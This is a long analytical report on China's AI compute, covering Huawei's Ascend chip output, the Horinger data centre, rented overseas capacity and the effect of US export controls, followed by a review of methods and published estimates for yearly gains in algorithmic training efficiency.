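The 950PR can use slower memory because Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, in which a chip processes the user's whole input at once. That stage requires a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip loads from memory. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer piece by piece.

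SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its wafers for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make only about 1 million H100e in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's total will probably be higher, because the calculation excludes smuggled HBM and chips without HBM, like the 950PR. Huawei's roadmap contains no more chips of that kind, but the company could add some if memory stayed scarce.

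Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030 if Chinese memory production expands as much as optimistic projections suggest. That would be less than a fifth of the nearly 100 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would then come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in 2024. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, note that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September. A technique for stacking processor dies will not reach the Ascend line until 2030.

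In the meantime, Huawei connects more chips in each system. Its next system will link 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's usual system. But data in Huawei's system passes through several layers of shared switches, so the software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

### Ascend chips at work

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates these limits. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much power the chips could draw. They found four suitable buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three were running, judging partly by water vapour and blurred fan blades. Using Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside, they estimated that there were about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B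 chips, together equal to 81,000 H100e, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power of the site's three running buildings at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent (H100e). A Blackwell system needs about 0.8 kilowatts for the same capacity. The same source projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

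DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, plans a cluster of similar capacity. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would add about 81,000 H100e. Those chips equal half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the cluster will probably take some time to fill.

Inference on Ascend chips already works at scale. TechNode reported that DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950s handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Training on them has been harder. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek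 Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If it is true, the software for training on Chinese chips has improved a good deal.

Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unstable, poorly documented Chinese software. Grunewald reports that financing documents suggest Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

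### Capacity rented abroad

Cloud companies do not publish how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk estimated ranges for known clusters, chiefly a large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a multiplier to account for unknown clusters. Its central estimate, 1.03 million H100e, is about half the stock inside China. King (2026) similarly concluded in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of the American cloud could raise China's computing capacity by more than 60 per cent.

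ChinaTalk also checked its total from the demand side, and the result matches almost exactly. The match is much weaker confirmation than it seems, because it depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that China's AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. At 55 per cent utilisation they need about 431,000, and training brings the minimum to 558,000. The analysis then assumes that only a fifth of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, which gives 2.8 million. A share of 30 per cent would give 1.9 million, and 10 per cent would give 5.6 million.

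The delay in sending data to and from China should matter little for large training runs on rented capacity abroad, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented capacity for such runs, but China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle.

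The rental market began to shrink soon after the American rule of 19 November. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused loans. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these chips.

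### Why the effect takes time

Export controls reduce the flow of new chips into China but leave existing ones in place. If China's share of the world stock is b when a limit starts, its share of new capacity afterwards is a, and the world stock grows by a factor g each year, then:

China's share after t years = a + (b − a) ÷ g^t

China's share of new capacity has probably fallen to about 5 per cent. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 40,000 H200s come to 920,000. If other Chinese chipmakers add 200,000 and smugglers 300,000 to 600,000, China adds around 1.5 million of the 30 million added worldwide. The table starts with China holding 10 per cent of the stock.

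| Growth of the world stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 7.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 1.3 times a year | 8.8% | 8.0% | 7.3% |

Rapid growth in computing capacity makes the controls take effect sooner, because old chips quickly become a small part of the total. China's stock still rises from about 2 million to 3.5 million H100e in 2026, so Chinese developers can train larger models every year even as they fall further behind in capacity.

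Stockpiles and gaps in the rules further delay the effect of the controls. HBM bought in late 2024 will keep the restrictions that began that December from fully affecting Huawei until 2027. The H800s that China bought in the one year they were legal gave it half as much capacity as all its H20s.

### What China would have had without controls

Without the controls, Chinese companies would have got more capacity for the same budget. They spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which added about 220,000 H100e. At the 2024 price of $28,200, the same money would have bought about 640,000 H100s. The loss was smaller than the difference between these figures, because the H20 is better at inference than its rating implies. Buyers of smuggled chips also pay perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the normal price.

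They might well have spent more too, but nobody knows how much. The table shows three possible Chinese shares of all capacity sold by the end of 2025 and compares each with the 2.0 million H100e in the country and the 3.05 million that Chinese companies could use, including rented chips.

| China's share without controls | Capacity (H100e) | Reduction in chips in China | Reduction in usable capacity |
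|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.1 million | 34% | 1% |
| 20% | 4.1 million | 51% | 26% |
| 25% | 5.1 million | 61% | 40% |

China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which suggests a low share. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could pay for chips with money from their other businesses. The table is also based on the assumption that Chinese companies would not have rented computing capacity abroad if they could import chips freely, although some would have done so to serve foreign customers.

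The controls therefore seem to have substantially cut the number of advanced chips inside China by the end of 2025, but renting may have made up for much of the loss. The controls' effect is probably larger now, because China's share of new capacity has fallen and the United States has started to restrict renting too.

Some of the benefit to the United States comes from the general shortage of chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that making chips for China can use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. If China had owned 4.1 million H100e and all the extra chips had come from the American stock, the United States would have had about three times China's computing capacity instead of seven times.

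### Whether the controls help Huawei

Supporters of the controls point to the size of the remaining gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei's production increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. It also calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more capacity than it could make itself until at least 2028. Critics reply that chips still reach China despite the controls, and that the controls push China to replace American chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* agrees that smuggling significantly undermines the controls, but recommends better enforcement instead of looser rules.

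Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that tighter controls have sped up the use of Chinese chips. This is plausible for demand. Without Nvidia as a competitor, Huawei gets more customers, whose engineers help it find and fix faults in its software. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American controls.

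Controls on equipment and memory, however, hurt Huawei by limiting how many chips it can make and how good they are. Allowing more Nvidia sales while keeping those controls would also expose Huawei to more competition, but only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips, which it has mostly refused to do.

China is also investing in tools that the controls do not cover. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of die-bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Bonding could eventually let Huawei compete with newer dies by stacking older ones, but large AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips.

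Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares American policies by the ratio of computing capacity in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. Strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7 that year and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Under strict enforcement, the ratio in 2030 could be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows quickly.

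## Measuring how algorithms reduce the compute needed for training

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls each year, probably by a factor of 2.5 to 10. Published central estimates range more widely, from 1.6 to 60 times a year. They vary mainly because developers improved their algorithms and enlarged their training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

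### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers judge the efficiency of a training method by the compute it needs to reach a fixed result, such as a certain score on a test. To compare two methods, they divide one requirement by the other:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

For example, a new method that reaches a score of 80 per cent with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25 has a gain of 4. If a second improvement has a gain of 1.5 with or without the first, the two together have a gain of 6.

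*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives a central estimate of 7.2 for the factor gained from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a 95 per cent range of 3.3 to 45.7.

A single figure can describe the compute savings from better algorithms only if the gain is the same at every scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that researchers can compare 2020 and 2024 methods by how much less compute the new ones need to match an old result, or by how much more the old ones need to match a new result. The two measures can differ a lot, as in this invented example.

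| | 2020 methods (FLOP) | 2024 methods (FLOP) | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach a score of 40 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 | 1.8 times |
| To reach a score of 70 | 10^27 | 10^24 | 1,000 | 5.6 times |

Effective compute is the amount that base-year methods would need to match today's results, so the right figure here would be 1,000. Nobody trains outdated designs with enormous amounts of compute, so researchers can usually measure only how much less compute new methods need to match old results. Most assume that old methods would need more compute by the same factor to match today's results.

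### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure a gain is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare how much compute each used. Hernandez and Brown (2020), who worked at OpenAI, did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's top five labels included the right one for 79.1 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test. They trained open-source versions of later networks from scratch and calculated how much compute each had used by the time it matched AlexNet.

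EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute to train than AlexNet, from 2012. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much arithmetic. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months, or grown 1.7-fold a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain.

Because the researchers run the training themselves, they know exactly how much compute each design used, but the result still depends on choices about training. AlexNet took 90 passes through the images to reach its final accuracy, but it had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62. If its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the later networks' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) fall smoothly instead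 of in sudden steps, which often raised those networks' measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Progress also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years, or by a factor of about four each year. Training newer models to match an older result doesn't measure the advance that first made that result possible. No system before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, so there was no earlier compute figure to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown thought such advances might be worth a factor of 100 or more, and that 44 could therefore be a serious underestimate.

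The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small model, with about 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as they can. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) calculates from the contest's records that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 28-fold overall. Adding rough estimates of the gains from better training data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

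Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years because the contest's starting point resembles GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants achieved the gain in about two years, presumably with help from ideas that other researchers had published since GPT-2. Spread over two years, the gain would be more than fivefold per year. The contest's small scale is another weakness, since some of the winning tricks probably don't work on larger models.

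Almost all the time contestants saved came from doing fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. This suggests that estimates based on FLOP miss little by leaving out such improvements, although the contest began with software that was already fast.

### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Retraining every important language model would be very expensive. A cheaper approach is to collect published results and fit a formula to them. Ho and colleagues (2024) started with a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training data:

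L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from results. Increasing N or D shrinks its term and so reduces the loss.

The researchers then assumed that better algorithms work like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow at a steady rate:

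L = E + A ÷ (N × e^(n × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(d × t))^β

Here t is the number of years since the base year, and n and d are the growth rates due to algorithms. For example, if d is 0.69 and we ignore any gain in the use of parameters, a model trained on 1 billion words one year after the base year does as well as an equally large model trained on 2 billion words in the base year.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. In terms of doubling times:

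1 ÷ doubling time of compute = 1 ÷ doubling time of parameters + 1 ÷ doubling time of data

If algorithms double effective parameters every 28 months and effective data every 12, they double effective compute every 8.4 months.

The data came from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers had each model's size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

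They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten versions of the formula that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months and a wider range, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate but gave a 90 per cent range of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes "2-6x per year" from this research, which matches the earlier, narrower range. Readers of that report could easily think the rate is known much more precisely than it is.

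Using a similar fit for image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that efficiency doubled about every nine months, with a 95 per cent range of 3.6 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's retraining method gave 16 months, which falls within that range, but the central estimates imply quite different rates of improvement, 2.5 times a year for the fit and 1.7 for retraining. Part of the gap may come from improvements in GPU software that retraining did not capture.

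Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the language-model trend implies a gain in training efficiency of about 22,000-fold. The dataset doesn't directly show a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues combined tests of individual innovations with published results and could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales.

### Inferring efficiency from benchmark scores

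Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are closer than loss to what users care about. But models often reach nearly full marks on a benchmark within a year or two, so no single one covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 38 of them on one scale using this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88 per cent, and a model one unit below it scores 12 per cent. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models were scored on several benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. It puts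 GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The next step is to divide capability between compute and everything else:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with training compute, and b reflects the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in training recipe. They had enough data for three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the training compute adds about 0.12 units of capability.

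With k fixed, b is whatever compute does not explain. Among the most capable models, it rose by 0.297 units a year:

gain per year = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The three families give different values of k, and the result is very sensitive to it. The estimated gain is a factor of 4 a year using k from LLaMA 2 alone and 20 using k from LLaMA 3.1. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

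They found a higher rate, a factor of about 9 per year (range 3 to 40), at what they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. This frontier consists of the models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that got the most out of their compute. The most capable models may instead lead because they had larger budgets. The lower rate therefore seems better for tracking the largest training runs, and the higher one for tracking the best available methods. However, choosing models with the highest b also favours those with underestimated training compute, because they look more efficient than they are.

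Other analyses of the same data gave 2.7, 3.5, 10 and 20 times a year. The figure of 10 is the median across levels of capability. For each level, the analysis tracked the models that reached it with less compute than any before, and the results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year.

### Estimates since late 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, applied this last method, with a different index of capability, to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Across capability levels, the median yearly reduction in training compute was 16-fold, and an average with subjective weights was about 60-fold. Combining this with earlier research, MIRI expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. These rates are for matching what another model has already achieved, which is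 easier than achieving it for the first time.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess for the efficiency gain of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This includes gains from post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The review also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of 3 times a year, with a range of 2 to 40. Finally, it makes a simple comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The newer model took about the same amount of compute to train but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

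The newest figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, at about 2.5 times a year with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli combined four estimates. He wanted to know how efficiently developers can run models, so he gave half the weight to an estimate based on falling inference prices. He gave the other half to three training estimates, including the one by Ho and colleagues (2024) but none of the higher ones based on recent benchmark scores. His result therefore conflicts less with Epoch AI's figure of 10 than it appears to.

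| Source | Period | Task | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | Retraining to fixed accuracy | 1.7 | None given |
| Hernandez and Brown | Three years to 2017 | Translation | Compute to reach fixed quality | 4 | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | From 2012 | Image recognition | Fitted scaling law | 2.5 | 1.4–10 (95%) |
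| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Predicting text | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%), later 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks | Capability scale, k from model families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), best algorithms | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks | Capability scale, k from model families | 9 | 3–40 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | To 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
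| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Index of benchmarks | Trend in the least compute needed | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%), around a guess of 20 |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Predicting text, small models | Retraining to fixed loss | 1.6, or 2.2 with data | None given |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | All training | Judgement from the literature | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | 2012–2025 | Mixed | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

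*The Closing Window* (2026) summarises published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains as ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Both figures are central estimates, and the uncertainty around each extends well outside that range.

Some writers see more agreement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months: the 2024 fit, an analysis of inference prices, and a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the price analysis concerns running models, not training them, and Amodei may have known the published research when he guessed. The sources support a several-fold yearly reduction better than any particular number.

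The best-supported estimate for pre-training alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year, at least up to 2023. The higher estimates mostly cover later models and include some post-training. Progress may well have sped up, but the table can't confirm this because the estimates for later models also use different methods.

### Separating compute from algorithms

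Newer models usually have both better algorithms and more training compute. If every model had twice the compute of the one before and slightly better algorithms, no statistical method could use the results alone to separate the two effects.

The Rosetta Stone formula shows how much depends on the division. Suppose that the capability of the best models rises by 0.55 units a year and their training compute by a factor of 4.5. Compute then explains k × ln 4.5 of the rise, and algorithms explain the rest:

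gain per year = e^(0.55 ÷ k) ÷ 4.5

| Value of compute, k | Units a year from compute | Units a year from algorithms | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22 times |
| 0.168 (average of three families) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9 times |
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5 times |
| 0.22 (all models together) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7 times |

Every row accounts for the same total progress, so if compute matters less than researchers think, algorithms must have improved much faster. Because the estimate depends exponentially on k, a modest change in k changes it eightfold.

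The last row uses the k that Ho and colleagues (2025) found when they fitted one line through all the models. That value is probably too high, because models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms, so the line attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. The main strength of their approach is that it avoids this problem by using model families trained with one recipe. But all three families come from one company, and the method assumes k is the same for every other developer.

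Adding the release date to the formula does not solve the problem either. Compute and release date rise together, so small changes in the data can change how much of the improvement is attributed to each. When the researchers tried this, they estimated algorithmic progress at 20 times a year.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a related objection to the 2024 fit. That fit treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In reality some are ahead, and they may choose their training budgets accordingly. The resulting error could go either way:

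- If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit gives data some of the credit that algorithms deserve, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.
- If they use less data because they can win without it, data looks less useful than it is, and the estimated rate is too high.

Whitfill simulated this using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress in the use of data at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers.

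The published rate of algorithmic progress may be too high. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated β, the exponent for data in the scaling law, at 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed. They calculated progress in the use of data by dividing the yearly improvement by β, so a β nine times too small makes that growth rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the compute needed would halve about every six years instead of every eight months.

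The factor of nine is an extreme case, and Whitfill calls it a first-pass figure because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. A correction that large would also be hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b, which came out only five years after GPT-3 and far outperformed it with similar training compute.

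Experiments could settle much of this. Researchers would train models with old and new methods at several scales and choose the compute themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did. Each run at the scale of today's best models would cost millions of dollars.

### Missing models, benchmark training and better data

Many leading developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models, so researchers have to estimate it or leave those models out. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author accepts that leaving out proprietary models is a weakness and expects this to make the estimate of progress too low. This is plausible if the companies that publish least have the best methods.

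With so few models, comparing a single pair can also produce absurd estimates of progress. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The gap reflects different choices the two companies made at about the same time. Treating it as a month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

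Existing estimates also leave out some compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. This apparent 33-fold gain depended on BERT having already been trained. Distillation helps developers catch up with less compute, but it does not give the leaders a similar gain on their largest models. Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded known distilled models from their main estimate. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5 times a year, although developers do not always disclose distillation.

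Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with ones they do not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about the effect of doubling their training compute. The difference was not statistically significant, and even if real, it would explain little of a gain that compounds over several years. But the test would not detect training that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark without making models more useful.

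Gains from better data are harder to separate from gains from better algorithms. If developers remove junk from their training text and reach the same loss with half as much of it, the 2024 fit records the same gain as if they had invented a better algorithm. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* deliberately counts both, which makes sense for effective compute because both let the same chips achieve more. But the source of a gain affects who can use it. An algorithm can spread through a published paper, while a company may spend billions of dollars on its data and keep them secret.

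Estimates based on pre-training are too low because they leave out the benefits of post-training, which are large. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Estimates based on benchmark scores include some of these benefits but often leave out some of the compute that post-training used, which can make them too high. Anthropic has informally put the gain from post-training at 3 times a year. Multiplying this by the 2.7 for pre-training gives about 8 times a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10, but the agreement is weak evidence because Anthropic has not explained how it got its figure.

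## Where training efficiency gains come from and whether they depend on scale

The switch from older networks to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data probably account for most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the gain that researchers attributed to better algorithms came from larger training runs. The main evidence comes from small experiments that Gundlach and colleagues first published in November 2025, and their estimate of the total gain depends on a long extrapolation.

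### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with its older equivalent, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after it | 1.87 times |
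| Adam, which adapts the size of each adjustment to the parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separate results for four parts (all those in the table except Adam) predicts a gain of 3.55×. When the researchers reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33× based on fitted curves, or 2.7× when they compared the training runs directly. They attribute the shortfall to old parts working badly in a new design, which makes each part look too important when it is swapped alone.

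At this small scale, the full modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language network before 2017. The 2024 fit by Ho and colleagues had implied a gain of about 22,000 times.

An ablation can only find gains from the innovations that researchers think to test, and other evidence suggests that small models improved by more than ablations show. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that changes to the learning algorithm since the transformer have brought perhaps another tenfold gain. The NanoGPT speedrun, which started from a transformer, produced a roughly 28-fold gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, although faster hardware may account for part of that. All of these gains are still far smaller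 than 22,000-fold.

### Two curves with different slopes

Much of the missing gain could come from innovations that help more as compute grows. On a log-log graph, loss falls with compute in roughly a straight line, once we subtract the loss that no amount of compute can remove. A new method whose line is parallel to the old one cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale, while a steeper line means that factor grows with scale.

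In this invented example, the remaining loss is proportional to C^−0.08 with the old method and C^−0.10 with the new one, where C is training compute.

| Remaining loss | Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 times |
| 0.63 | 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^22 | 9.5 times |
| 0.40 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 30 times |

The innovation is the same in every row, and it is worth ten times as much in the last row as in the first only because the training run is larger.

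To look for such differences, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, on the same web text. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier piece directly. The researchers fitted this curve to the best results of each type:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^−b

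| Network | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the four older parts | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Ten times as much compute cuts the remaining loss by 14 per cent for an LSTM and 19 per cent for a modern transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives the growth of the transformer's advantage:

gain ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

The gain therefore rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, which fits the measurements fairly well. An earlier version of the paper put the gain at 6.3 for transformers trained with 10^15 FLOP, and it was 26 at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI.

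The researchers treat the improvements to the transformer since 2017 as independent of scale because the exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are close. But by the same formula, that difference would still increase the efficiency gain by a factor of about 2.3 as training compute rises from 10^15 to 10^23 FLOP.

### Accounting for the total

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide additional compute between model size and training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of it into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow by about the same factor, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces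 the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24.

The current version of the paper extends both effects to the largest models of 2023 and finds a total 3,360-fold gain since 2012, with 88 per cent of it from scale-dependent changes. That share is in logarithmic terms because gains multiply, so scale-dependent changes brought about a 1,300-fold gain and everything else a 2.6-fold gain.

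The estimated total gain has varied considerably between versions, but the share has barely changed. Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930-fold and the share at close to 90 per cent in their ICML 2026 version. An extrapolation to the larger training runs of 2025 gave a total of 21,400-fold and a share of 91 per cent.

Ho and colleagues found that the transformer produced a sevenfold gain, which was only about 20 per cent of their total on a logarithmic scale. They warned that this share could be too low if the transformer also helped developers make productive use of more compute, and the new experiments suggest that it did.

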